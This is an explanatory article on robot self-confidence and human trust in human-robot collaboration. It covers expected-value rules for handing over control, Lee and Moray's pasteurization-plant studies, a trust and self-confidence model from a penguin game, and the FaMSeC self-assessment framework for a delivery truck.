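# Robot self-confidence and human trust in human-robot collaboration

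## What the robot and the human each have to estimate

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot share a task, and in most forms control can pass between them during the task. When it should pass depends partly on two estimates of how likely the robot is to do the task well. The robot can compute one, which engineers call its self-confidence. The person forms the other, a belief that is the core of what psychologists call trust in a machine. The two estimates rest on different information and lead to different actions. If the estimate is low, the robot asks for help or gives up the task, whereas the person steps in.

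In a hypothetical mission, a person watches a tracked robot explore an unmapped tunnel. Their screen shows the growing map and the view from the robot's cameras. The robot drives into a narrow passage and stops. It may free itself in a few seconds, as it sometimes does, or it may stay there until the mission time runs out. The person can send it elsewhere by placing a waypoint on the map.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, put 27 people in this seat, in a simulator with four tunnels and one permitted intervention per tunnel. Novices stepped in earliest, usually at a visible sign of trouble such as a halt near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot longer to recover. The researchers then ran the simulation onward from each intervention to see how much more tunnel the robot covered. After a novice's waypoint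 the gain over leaving the robot alone was not statistically significant; after the waypoints of more experienced people it was. In one of the four tunnels the robot did better without any human help. (Only five participants counted as experienced, and the analysis treats the four runs of one participant as independent, so the exact significance levels deserve little weight.)

So the person at the screen has to estimate how the robot will do if left alone and how things will go after an intervention.

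### Competence and four estimates

Competence is how well the robot would actually do a given task in given conditions. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) add in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that competence is only meaningful relative to a competency standard, the result that some evaluator counts as good enough. A delivery robot may be competent if the standard is arriving within the hour but not if it is arriving with nothing broken. Once the task, conditions and standard are fixed, competence can often be written as one number, the robot's true chance of success.

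Robot self-confidence is the robot's own estimate of that number. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) defines it as an agent's "perceived ability to achieve assigned goals" after the agent accounts for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its reasoning and execution. The term comes from psychology, but software can calculate self-confidence, for instance by simulating the task many times, and the definition does not require the robot to feel anything.

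Human trust is the person's belief about the robot's competence, to the extent that this belief makes them willing to rely on the robot. Human self-confidence is the person's belief about how well they would do the task themselves. In some experiments, plant operators chose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust with their self-confidence.

The fourth estimate, robot trust in the human, is the robot's estimate of how well the person would do the task or judge what should be done. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, give the example of a robot that helps someone lay a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot can offer to carry the dishes and leave the cutlery to them. They call this estimate "artificial trust" and use "natural trust" for the robot's estimate of how far the person trusts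 the robot. According to *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), researchers had until then rarely addressed a robot's trust in its human partner.

### Trust, reliance and good intentions

Trust is a belief about the robot, and reliance is the act of leaving the task to it. Lee and See (2004) distinguish the two in *Trust in automation*. They describe beliefs about a machine as shaping an attitude, which leads to an intention and then, if circumstances allow, to behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Lee and See define trust as the attitude and treat beliefs as its basis, but the belief is what matters for a rule that works with probabilities. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that much research on system performance defines or measures trust as reliance or compliance.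 Such studies cannot distinguish a person who trusts the robot from one who is too busy to intervene.

Trust between people depends on integrity and benevolence as well as ability, and the framework in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* likewise lists a team member's willingness separately from their competence. Most work on robots leaves out intention. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, justify this by noting that the person and the robot in their experiments share one measure of success, so the person has no reason to expect deception and trust depends only on perceived ability. That assumption seems fair for a robot arm that clears a table, but it would fail wherever people doubt what the robot is trying to do.

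Calibration is the match between an estimate and actual competence. Over-trust is trust above the robot's competence, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. A single task cannot show whether an estimate is well calibrated, but over many tasks, a well-calibrated robot should succeed at about eight in ten of those to which it assigns a 0.8 chance of success. Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 0.7 before every task is perfectly calibrated on average, but its reports don't help identify which tasks to hand over. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for the degree to which an estimate separates high capability from low.

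These errors correspond in behaviour to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, and disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers.

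People also misjudge themselves. In the tunnel study, novices rated confidence in their own interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced operators at 6.8, and those with intermediate experience at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered, but the novices' rating seems too high given what their waypoints achieved.

### When control should change hands

Suppose the robot has the task. It succeeds with probability *p*, and the human would succeed with probability *h*. Success brings a gain *V*, failure a loss *L*, and a change of control costs *c* in time, effort or disruption. The expected values are:

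- robot continues: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- human takes over: *hV* − (1 − *h*)*L* − *c*

Subtract the first from the second and most of the terms cancel. The human should take over when

(*h* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*.

In words, the human's advantage in success chance, multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure, has to exceed what is lost by switching. Being slightly better than the robot is not a sufficient reason to interrupt it. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied the same kind of expected-value reasoning to the earlier question of whether a designer should assign failure detection to a person or a machine. Their method uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

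The table-clearing task of Chen and colleagues illustrates the rule. A robot arm reaches for one object after another, and each time the person either lets it proceed or picks up the object themselves. If the robot succeeds, it scores 1 point for a plastic bottle, 2 for a can of fish and 3 for a wine glass. If it fails, it scores 0 for the bottle, −4 for the can and −9 for the glass. An intervention always scores 0. Leaving the glass to the robot is therefore better than intervening only if its chance of success, *p*, is above 3/4, since 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) must be positive. The threshold is 2/3 for the can and 0 for a bottle. (In the terms of the rule, the person never fails and the effort of stepping in cancels the whole gain, so for the glass *h* = 1 and *c* = 3.) Someone who put the robot's chance at 0.7 for every object would let it take the bottles and the can but stop it at the glass,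 so their reliance would change with the stakes even though their trust stayed the same.

In one of the group's studies, the robot could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid it would break. That may have been sensible given what they believed, but their beliefs were wrong.

The general difficulty with the rule is that neither party knows *p*. The human applies the rule using trust in place of *p*, and the robot applies it using self-confidence. If the result favours a change of control, the party that applied the rule starts the change. A change started by the human is called an intervention, and one started by the robot is called a handback.

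The following numbers are made up for illustration. Let *h* be 0.9, known to both parties, and let *c*/(*V* + *L*) be 0.1. Control should then pass to the human whenever *p* is below 0.8. If *p* is really 0.6, the human's advantage is 0.3, three times the 0.1 needed to justify the switch. A human whose trust is 0.85 estimates the advantage at only 0.05 and leaves the robot in control. The table shows the outcome for different pairs of estimates, with the average loss relative to the best choice as a share of *V* + *L*. In the last two rows, the true value of *p* is 0.85 instead, so the robot should keep the task.

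| True *p* | Human trust | Robot self-confidence | What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.6 | Robot hands back | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Nobody acts | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | Human steps in | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.85 | Human steps in needlessly | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.6 | Robot hands back needlessly | 0.05 |

The first three rows show how the two estimates complement each other. The harmful mistake occurs only when the robot's self-confidence and the human's trust are both too high, so a sound estimate by either the robot or the human is enough to prevent it.

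This arrangement protects only against missed switches, though. Either party can start a change of control alone, so one estimate that is too low is enough to cause a pointless switch, and the other party's better estimate cannot prevent it unless the two can exchange views first. With these numbers, a pointless switch does a quarter as much harm as a missed one, which makes the arrangement look attractive. If switching does a lot of harm and failure does little, two parties who can each interrupt the work may do worse than one.

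The illustration also assumes *h* is known, but in practice the robot and the human each have to estimate it. If the robot's self-confidence is 0.6 and it estimates the human's chance at only 0.65, it carries on under the rule, however good the human really is.

The robot in the tunnel study could not ask for help, but Jiang and colleagues asked participants what they would want. All but two said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred being asked to having to spot the trouble themselves.

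### Where each estimate gets its information

A robot's self-confidence comes from its internal models and its sensors. The usual internal model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and solving the MDP means finding a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Because the model contains probabilities and rewards, the robot can also use it to predict its own results.

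Other systems draw on written knowledge. In *iAm.md* (2026), a robot assesses its skills using a map of labelled objects, a document that describes the robot itself, and live attempts. With the document, an agent completed the first phase of the work in 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, the agent did not finish that phase within its 110-minute limit, and all 19 grasp attempts failed. The counts are small, but they suggest that information about the robot's own body matters here, as well as information about the room.

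Any such estimate is least reliable when performance depends on something the designers left out. Israelsen and colleagues divide the influences on a robot's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not. Unusual weather that degrades the sensors could easily fall into the second group, and a model that leaves out weather will still predict success in a storm.

The person sees little of these computations and has to judge the robot from the outside. According to Lee and See, people draw on how the machine has performed, what they understand of how it works, and what they believe its purpose to be. Reputation and gossip also influence them, especially before any direct experience. It is less certain how much the sources other than performance contribute, because Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the evidence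 for them consists mostly of correlations between questionnaire answers and use. Observed performance can mislead too. Israelsen and colleagues argue that people's ability to judge what other people can do does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in different ways. Someone who has seen a robot get through one narrow tunnel may assume it has a general skill that it lacks.

Trust is also hidden from the robot, which sees only what the person does. Chen and colleagues therefore model it with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state cannot be observed directly. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, and updates it after each observation, such as an intervention at the wine glass.

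The two estimates are less likely to fail together if they draw on different sources of information. A person watching the camera feed can see a storm that the robot's model leaves out, and the robot can detect a slipping grip that nobody at a screen would notice. Suppose, again only for illustration, that trust and self-confidence are each too high in one out of five tasks that call for a change of control. If the errors are independent, both parties miss the need for a change in one out of 25 of these tasks. If the person's trust follows the robot's reports, they both miss it in one out of five, as often as the robot would alone.

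## Plant operators who choose between automatic and manual control

The idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves owes much to experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run the plant, using either its three automatic controllers or manual control. The researchers introduced transient and continuous faults to see how the operators would respond.

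After each trial, the operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, and the researchers recorded the percentage of automatic control the operators had used.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on the plant. In the first, even a transient fault kept affecting trust for several trials. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports similar simulations, in which people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust.

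### Trust minus self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, operators' choices between automatic and manual control followed the combination of their trust in the automation and their self-confidence, rather than trust alone. They tended to use the automation if they trusted it more than themselves, and to control the plant manually if they trusted themselves more.

Lee and Moray published an equation for this in 1994, which Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, reproduce. In slightly simpler symbols:

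*U*(*t*) = *φU*(*t* − 1) + *w*₁[*T*(*t*) − *S*(*t*)] + *w*₂*B* + *e*(*t*)

*U*(*t*) is the percentage of automatic control in trial *t*, *T* is the trust rating and *S* is the self-confidence rating. *B* is the operator's individual bias for or against manual control, and *e* is random fluctuation. The weight *w*₁ sets how much the difference between trust and self-confidence matters, *w*₂ sets how much the bias matters, and *φ* sets how much of the previous trial's use of automation carries over into trial *t*.

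Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators give both ratings on a ten-point scale, *φ* is 0.6, the bias term is 20, and each point by which trust exceeds self-confidence adds 4 percentage points. An operator whose trust equals their self-confidence then settles at 50% automatic control. Two operators both rate their trust at 6, but one rates their own skill at 4 and settles at 70% automatic control, while the other rates it at 8 and settles at 30%. A researcher who measured only trust could not explain why the second operator uses manual control more.

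Now suppose a fault cuts the first operator's trust from 6 to 2. Their use of automation should also end up near 30%, but the equation gives 54% in the next trial, then 44%, then 39%. The model has this inertia because use in each trial depends partly on use in the one before, so a fault can still have an effect several trials later. Looking back one trial was apparently enough. In *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts Lee and Moray's work to cockpits, Raeth and Reising (1998) report Moray's explanation that going back two or three trials did not improve the fit.

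The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The comparison of trust with self-confidence doesn't explain all of this close fit. The previous trial predicts the next one well when an operator rarely changes anything, and the bias term absorbs lasting differences between people.

The bias seems to reflect a real difference between operators, not just improve the model's fit. In Lee's third experiment, the model also worked under different faults, and the operators' biases matched their general attitudes towards automation. So two people with the same trust and self-confidence can still choose differently.

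Lee and Moray's equation has no term for stakes. An operator who followed it, unlike one who applied the expected-value rule, would react to a two-point gap in the same way whether a mistake wasted one batch or wrecked the plant. This omission may matter little in a laboratory task where the stakes hardly vary. Raeth and Reising added a term for danger because they wanted to predict how pilots behave in combat, but they based it on their reading of the literature, not on new data on pilots.

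Later engineers have also given a robot the mirror-image rule, under which it compares its trust in the human with its own self-confidence.

### Persisting with manual control

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. The others kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure.

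Lee and Moray conclude that this pattern reflects a bias towards persisting with manual control. A general reluctance to switch would slow changes in both directions, so it does not explain the pattern well. Nor does the inertia in the equation, since *φ* slows a move towards automation as much as a move away from it. Operators were not avoiding extra work either, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as giving manual commands. The two situations are not quite symmetrical, since an operator whose automatic control has become impossible has little choice, whereas one who is struggling by hand can hope to recover. People who stay in manual control also get no fresh evidence of what the automation can do, which may contribute to the pattern.

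Gao and Lee's 2006 model represents persistence differently. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the operator's preference for automatic over manual control shifts gradually with information about how capable each is, and the operator switches only when the preference passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small advantage for either mode doesn't change the choice, much as with the cost *c* in the expected-value rule.

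It is unclear how general the bias towards manual control is. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee (a different Lee), Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with undergraduates, who used automatic control more than manual, unlike the original operators. Attitudes to automation may have changed in 25 years, or the two groups may have differed in some other way. Either would be a reason not to assume that a bias measured in one group applies to another.

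Trust affects what operators notice as well as what they choose. In his fourth experiment, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Someone who trusts a controller too much will therefore tend to check it less, and may see a fault late or not at all. Too much trust distorts the operator's comparison of trust with self-confidence, and can also keep the operator from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

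### How the two beliefs affect each other

Lee and Moray's equation predicts a choice from the two ratings. Williams and colleagues also wanted to model how the ratings change. In their online game, people steered a penguin across the screen, trying to be quick and avoid six obstacles. Before each of ten trials, the player chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", and after each trial they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. The assistant only multiplied the player's mouse input by a number between 0.7 and 1.5, which the researchers changed once, after the fifth trial. Whether this helped depended on the player. The researchers excluded 27 people who seemed not to be trying, which left 340.

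The researchers fitted a partially observable Markov decision process without rewards, so the model describes behaviour but does not choose actions for the assistant. It has four hidden states, one for each combination of low or high trust with low or high self-confidence. Evidence about the state comes from whether the player turns the assistant on and whether they report low or high self-confidence. The researchers kept the trust ratings back to test the model. The chance of moving to another state depends on the level of assistance and on whether collisions and game time went up or down since the last trial. The model is "coupled" because the next levels of trust and self-confidence each depend on the current levels of both.

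The table gives some of the fitted probabilities in percent, first that the player turns the assistant on and then that trust will be high in the next trial. A "better" trial had fewer collisions and a shorter time than the one before, and a "worse" trial had more collisions and a longer time. The assistant damped the mouse input (0.7 to 0.9), left it near normal (1.0 to 1.2) or amplified it (1.3 to 1.5).

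| Trust / self-confidence now | Assistant on | Better, damped | Better, near normal | Better, amplified | Worse, damped | Worse, near normal | Worse, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | 51 | 100 | 2 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Low / high | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High / low | 50 | 27 | 22 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| High / high | 89 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 32 | 94 | 97 |

In the two rows with high self-confidence, trust mostly stays the same, although players with high trust understandably often lose it when they do worse while the assistant is damping their mouse. Trust fluctuates more in the rows with low self-confidence. Williams and colleagues explain this by attribution, meaning whom people credit or blame for a result. For example, they suggest that players with low trust and low self-confidence blame themselves for a worse trial, so their trust in the assistant can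 rise even as results fall.

Self-confidence changes much less than trust does. Across all 72 combinations of state and input in the paper's appendix, the chance that it stays at its current level is at least 66%. In this model, self-confidence has a large effect on how trust changes, while trust affects self-confidence much less.

(The paper's discussion states that after a worse trial with near-normal or amplified input, players with high trust very probably lose it whatever their self-confidence. Its appendix does not agree. For players with high self-confidence, it gives a 94% or 97% chance that trust stays high, as in the table.)

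The low self-confidence rows are not reliable enough to rely on. The fitting procedure produces four unnamed states, which the researchers labelled afterwards, using self-reports to identify self-confidence and mainly use of the assistant to identify trust. But the two states with low self-confidence have almost the same use of the assistant, 51% and 50%, and the one labelled "high trust" has the lower figure. If those two labels were swapped, the account of credit and blame would largely reverse. The data are also sparse for this much detail. Ten trials from each of 340 people give 3,060 transitions, an average of about 42 for each of the 72 combinations, and some combinations are surely much rarer than that. Repeated fitting gave nearly the same probabilities each time, which shows that the algorithm converges consistently on this dataset, but data from another 340 players might still give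 different probabilities.

The players' own ratings are easier to interpret. With other factors held constant, self-confidence was about 8 points lower after one collision than after none, and about 25 points lower after five, whereas collisions had no clear effect on trust. Trust was about 29 points higher when the assistant was on. The researchers defined trust for the players as "assured reliance", so some of that difference could come from players who gave a high rating only because they had just relied on the assistant. Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise together. Subtracting one from the other loses information, since a player who is low on both can get the same result as a player who is high on both.

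### Whether the comparison rule holds

Williams and colleagues tested the comparison rule by using the difference between each player's ratings to predict whether that player would turn on the assistant. They scored the predictions by the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the rating difference scored 0.58, and those from their own model scored 0.72.

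The simple rule did badly, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers fitted 152 parameters to these players and appear to have computed the 0.72 on the same players, while the rule had no parameters to fit. They also tested the difference alone, without the past use and individual bias in Lee and Moray's equation. They found little sign of overfitting in cross-validation, so the gap is probably real, but it might be smaller for the full equation.

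The game is also an awkward test of the rule. In the pasteurization plant, more automatic control meant less manual control, but a player who turned on the penguin's assistant was still steering. Even a confident player could reasonably want the help, and in the fitted model, players with high trust and high self-confidence turn the assistant on 89% of the time.

The rule has failed elsewhere too. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to detect signals and relied on an aid even though they trusted it less than themselves. They also cite work suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence prefer more automation, although the difference between the two would predict no preference. On this evidence, self-confidence helps explain why people with equal trust behave differently, but subtracting it from trust is too crude a way to combine them.

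Jiang and colleagues' 2026 study of a simulated tunnel robot is loosely comparable. Novices intervened earlier than experienced operators despite almost equal confidence, so if the comparison rule applied, the experienced operators must have trusted the robot more. However, the confidence ratings were about the interventions, not about how well participants could have explored the tunnel themselves.

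The model by Williams and colleagues uses only changes in performance, so it treats a skilled player who improves slightly like a poor player who does the same. It also assumes that one set of probabilities fits everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the individual biases that Lee found. The researchers want to study these differences between people, try the model in other settings, and use it to design automation that corrects a person's trust and self-confidence or divides control based on them.

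Neither the plant's controllers nor the penguin's assistant had any estimate of its own competence. A faulty controller could not hand the task back, so the operator had to notice the fault and decide to step in. A working controller also could not offer to take over from an operator who was failing. Every change of control depended on how the person compared their two beliefs, and the machine had no way to correct a wrong comparison.

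## A delivery robot that computes its own confidence

Unlike the plant's controllers, a robot with a model of its task can estimate its own competence. Brett Israelsen, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder developed a detailed proposal for doing this, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). Andrew Hutchins and colleagues, who coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015, had relied on designers to set the confidence values by hand. With FaMSeC, the robot calculates its scores from numbers that its planning software already produces (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022, *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*).

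The running example is a driverless truck that carries doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal them. Roadside sensors report where the gang is. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. A human dispatcher decides before departure whether to send the truck, but cannot steer it and does not know how its software works.

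The software treats the delivery as a Markov decision process whose states are the positions of the truck and the gang. In one version, the truck gains 1,000 points on arrival, loses 100 for every step on the road, and loses 1,000 if the gang catches it.

### Five reasons a delivery can fail

The framework is "factorized" because it scores several parts of the robot's decision-making separately. Each of its five factors should reveal a different kind of failure.

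| Factor | Failure it should reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | The task is too hard for the standard, even with a good plan | The gang sits on the only road to the destination |
| Solver quality | The planning software finds a poor plan where a better one exists | The truck's computer has too little time to search |
| Model quality | Events do not match the model's predictions | The gang moves faster than the model assumes |
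| Alignment quality | The model or its rewards misrepresent what the user wants | The dispatcher wants the doughnuts intact, but the rewards count only time and capture |
| Past experience | Similar tasks have gone differently from what the model and plan suggest | Other trucks have met ambushes that the model leaves out |

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have worked-out computations, and both assume that the other three factors are sound. Israelsen and colleagues explain why those three are harder to compute. Plans and rewards are numbers, so a program can compare them with other numbers. But the choice of states and rewards depends on a designer's judgement about the task, and there is no obvious standard for measuring that judgement. For alignment, a program might test whether the rewards rank situations as the user would, but the researchers know of no technique for testing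 whether the model includes everything the user cares about.

### Outcome assessment

The planning software already calculates the average total reward it expects, so one might simply use that as the confidence score. Israelsen and colleagues object that an average hides the spread of results, including the worst ones. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary, since multiplying them all by ten would leave the truck's driving unchanged. They therefore compare the whole range of predicted results with a standard that comes from outside the planner:

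1. The robot simulates the task many times under its plan, with fresh chance events in each run. Every run yields an outcome *z*, such as the total reward.
2. An evaluator, who might be the dispatcher or the truck's owner, sets the competency standard *z*∗, the lowest acceptable outcome.
3. The robot adds up the excess *z* − *z*∗ over all runs that beat the standard and divides by the total number of runs. This gives the upper partial moment, UPM.
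4. It does the same with the shortfall *z*∗ − *z* in the runs that miss the standard, which gives the lower partial moment, LPM.

The score is then

(UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ).

The score ranges from −1, when no run beats the standard, to 1, when no run misses it. The constant *k* controls how steeply the score changes around zero, and is 1 from here on.

For example, a delivery with an 80% chance of beating the standard by 10 points and a 20% chance of missing it by 30 has a UPM of 8 and an LPM of 6. Its score is 2/14, or about 0.14. If the bad outcome misses by 60 points instead, LPM rises to 12 and the score falls to −4/20, or −0.2, even though the chance of success is still 80%.

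UPM minus LPM is the average outcome minus the standard, and UPM plus LPM is the average distance from the standard in either direction. So the score is positive exactly when the average outcome exceeds the standard. The spread affects only the score's size, even though Israelsen and colleagues consider the average insufficient on its own.

Reporting a score in a few broad phrases can hide whether it is positive or negative. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes a robot that ran 100 simulations per task with a standard of zero and reported its score as one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good". It reported scores from −0.25 to 0.25 as "fair". Both deliveries above would be "fair", although the average outcome is acceptable in only one of them.

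The robot could also ignore the margins and count the runs on each side of the standard. UPM and LPM then become the chances of success and failure, and the score is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the predicted chance of success. Both deliveries would score 0.6. This version suits tasks that either succeed or fail, and its score converts directly into a probability. The version with margins doesn't convert directly, but it accounts for how bad a failure would be. Israelsen and colleagues chose the version with margins partly because people tend to judge gains and losses separately, from a reference point. They borrowed the ratio of UPM to LPM from financial portfolio analysis.

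They tested the score on simulated road networks with the standard set at zero, which the truck meets if it reaches the goal within ten steps without being caught. In one typical network, 10,000 runs fell into two clusters, with captures slightly more common than deliveries. The score was negative, and better planning could not have helped because the truck was already following an optimal plan. In three other networks, the score was −1 where the truck had no way past the gang, still negative where it had few routes to the goal, and positive where it had several.

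The score does not always reflect the size of possible gains and losses. An even chance of winning or losing 1 point scores 0, and so does an even chance of winning or losing 1,000. A robot that is certain to beat the standard scores 1, however small its margin. Using total reward can also obscure how well the truck evades the gang. Because the truck loses points for every step on the road, the optimal plan takes risks to arrive sooner, and the score mostly measures how well the truck does at arriving quickly. A later variant replaces total reward with ranked classes of outcome, which could be "captured", "delivered late" and "delivered on time", and measures how many ranks each run is above or below the standard.

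### Solver quality

A bad plan on an easy network can produce the same outcome score as a good plan on a hopeless one. Israelsen and colleagues show this by stopping the planning software on the easiest of their three networks before it had settled on a good plan. Every simulated run ended below zero, and the outcome score was −1. The score was correct for that plan, but a dispatcher might conclude that the roads were impassable when the software only needed more computing time.

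*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* uses an athlete to explain the difference between solver quality and the outcome score. A very good athlete can be too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low outcome score. A poor athlete may completely misjudge the state of the game, so when solver quality is low, the outcome score may not be trustworthy either.

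The researchers compare the solver on the truck, the "candidate", with a "trusted" solver that may use more time and memory than the truck can spare. They don't use the best possible plan as the benchmark because a robot that had it would simply follow it. In their experiments both solvers use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions from the current position and favours those that turn out well. The depth of the search is the number of actions it looks ahead.

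The trusted solver is too slow to run on the truck for every new network, so the researchers run it beforehand on many sample networks. They use the results to train a second program, the surrogate model, to predict the mean and spread of the rewards the solver would get on a new network. Before a delivery, the truck simulates its plan and compares the results with this prediction.

The comparison starts from the Hellinger distance *H*, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell curves with means *m*₁ (trusted) and *m*₂ (candidate) and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂,

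*H*² = 1 − √[2*s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)] × exp[−(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (4(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))].

A distance does not show which solver is better, so the formula adds a plus sign if the candidate has the higher mean and a minus sign if it has the lower one. (The 2018 paper has the sign this way round; the later paper prints the subtraction in reverse, which contradicts its own explanation of the scale.) It also needs a sense of proportion. If two solvers reliably earn 1 point and 2 points, their distributions do not overlap and *H* is close to 1, yet the difference is trivial if rewards on other networks run from −1,000 to 1,000. So the researchers multiply *H* by the square root of *f*, the difference in means divided by the whole range of rewards seen in training. They chose the square root because it gave reasonable results. With *M* for the signed product, the final score is

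2 / (1 + *e*^(−*M*/5)),

which is 1 for equally good solvers, near 0 for a much worse candidate and near 2 for a much better one.

The scale is less sensitive than the researchers intend. They describe the score as reaching its limits at about *M* = 1 and *M* = −1, but the formula gives only 1.10 and 0.90 at those values. Suppose the trusted solver averages 600 points and the candidate 300, both with a standard deviation of 300, and rewards range over 4,000 points. Then *H* is about 0.34, *M* is about −0.09 and the score is 0.99, so a candidate that earns half as much is rated almost equal to the trusted solver. In the researchers' synthetic example, a worse candidate scores 0.667 when the reward range is 5 and 0.002 when it is 0.05. Scores this low require a difference in means many times larger than the range that is supposed to contain the rewards.

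The order of the scores is still informative, as the experiments with search depth show. On a network of 13 intersections, with a trusted solver of depth 9, candidates of depth 6 to 10 scored about 1 and those of depth 1 to 3 scored much lower. On a network of 45 intersections, with a trusted solver of depth 25, only depths 22 and 28 came close. Solvers of depth 7 and 10 did very badly, though similar depths had been enough on the small network. A dispatcher who had watched the truck succeed on small networks would have had no reason to expect this.

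Surprisingly, the depth-1 solver scored 0.83 on the large network, better than the solvers of depth 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate solvers planned far enough ahead to make the robot hesitate but too few steps to find a way out, so it lost points by loitering.

These comparisons used direct simulations of both solvers. For the surrogate model, the researchers trained two small neural networks on 341 random road networks and varied the chance that the truck reaches the intersection it steers toward. With a trusted solver of depth 8, a depth-3 candidate was slightly better when that chance was 0.25 and slightly worse when it was 0.75. A depth-1 candidate was moderately worse at 0.25 and much worse at 0.75. The trusted solver may not be optimal, so a candidate can beat it. A score above 1 is therefore a reason to question the benchmark.

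The surrogate model's only inputs were that chance and the number of intersections, though the researchers acknowledge that the distances from the truck and the gang to the goal probably matter too. Two networks of equal size can therefore get the same benchmark even if the gang starts beside the goal in one of them. The solver score will then partly reflect the difficulty of the road.

### Why the score is not trust

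Self-confidence in this sense depends on a standard that somebody chooses. The following table applies different standards to the same delivery, which earns 10 points with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2.

| Standard *z*∗ | UPM | LPM | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| −20 | 24 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | −1 |

The same truck with the same plan can score as completely confident or not confident at all, depending on the standard. (In the last row, 80% of runs exactly meet the standard, but an exact match adds nothing to UPM. The variant with ranked outcomes corrects this by counting an exact match as a success.) A dispatcher's trust need not change when the truck's owner changes a setting in the software. A dispatcher who sees 0.85 without knowing the standard may assume that it refers to a much better delivery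 than it does.

The expected-value rule for a change of control requires a probability of success, which the outcome score does not provide. But a suitable choice of the standard *z*∗ can build the rule into the score. If *z* is the value of what happens when the robot carries on, and *z*∗ is the expected value of a human takeover minus the value lost in switching, the score is negative exactly when the human should take over. FaMSeC only reports the scores to the dispatcher and does not change what the robot does. In experiments, people who received the reports made better dispatch decisions.

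The score also comes from the robot's own model, whereas the dispatcher's trust can take in facts that the model leaves out.

### A robot with a wrong model

The main objection to the framework is that a robot that judges itself by its own model will be confidently wrong whenever the model is wrong. In the first example of outcome assessment, suppose the model puts the chance of success at 0.8 when it is really 0.5. The truck reports 0.14, but the correct score is −0.5. Running more simulations does not fix this. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimated chance of success from about 4 percentage points to about 0.4, but the estimate still centres on 0.8 rather than 0.5.

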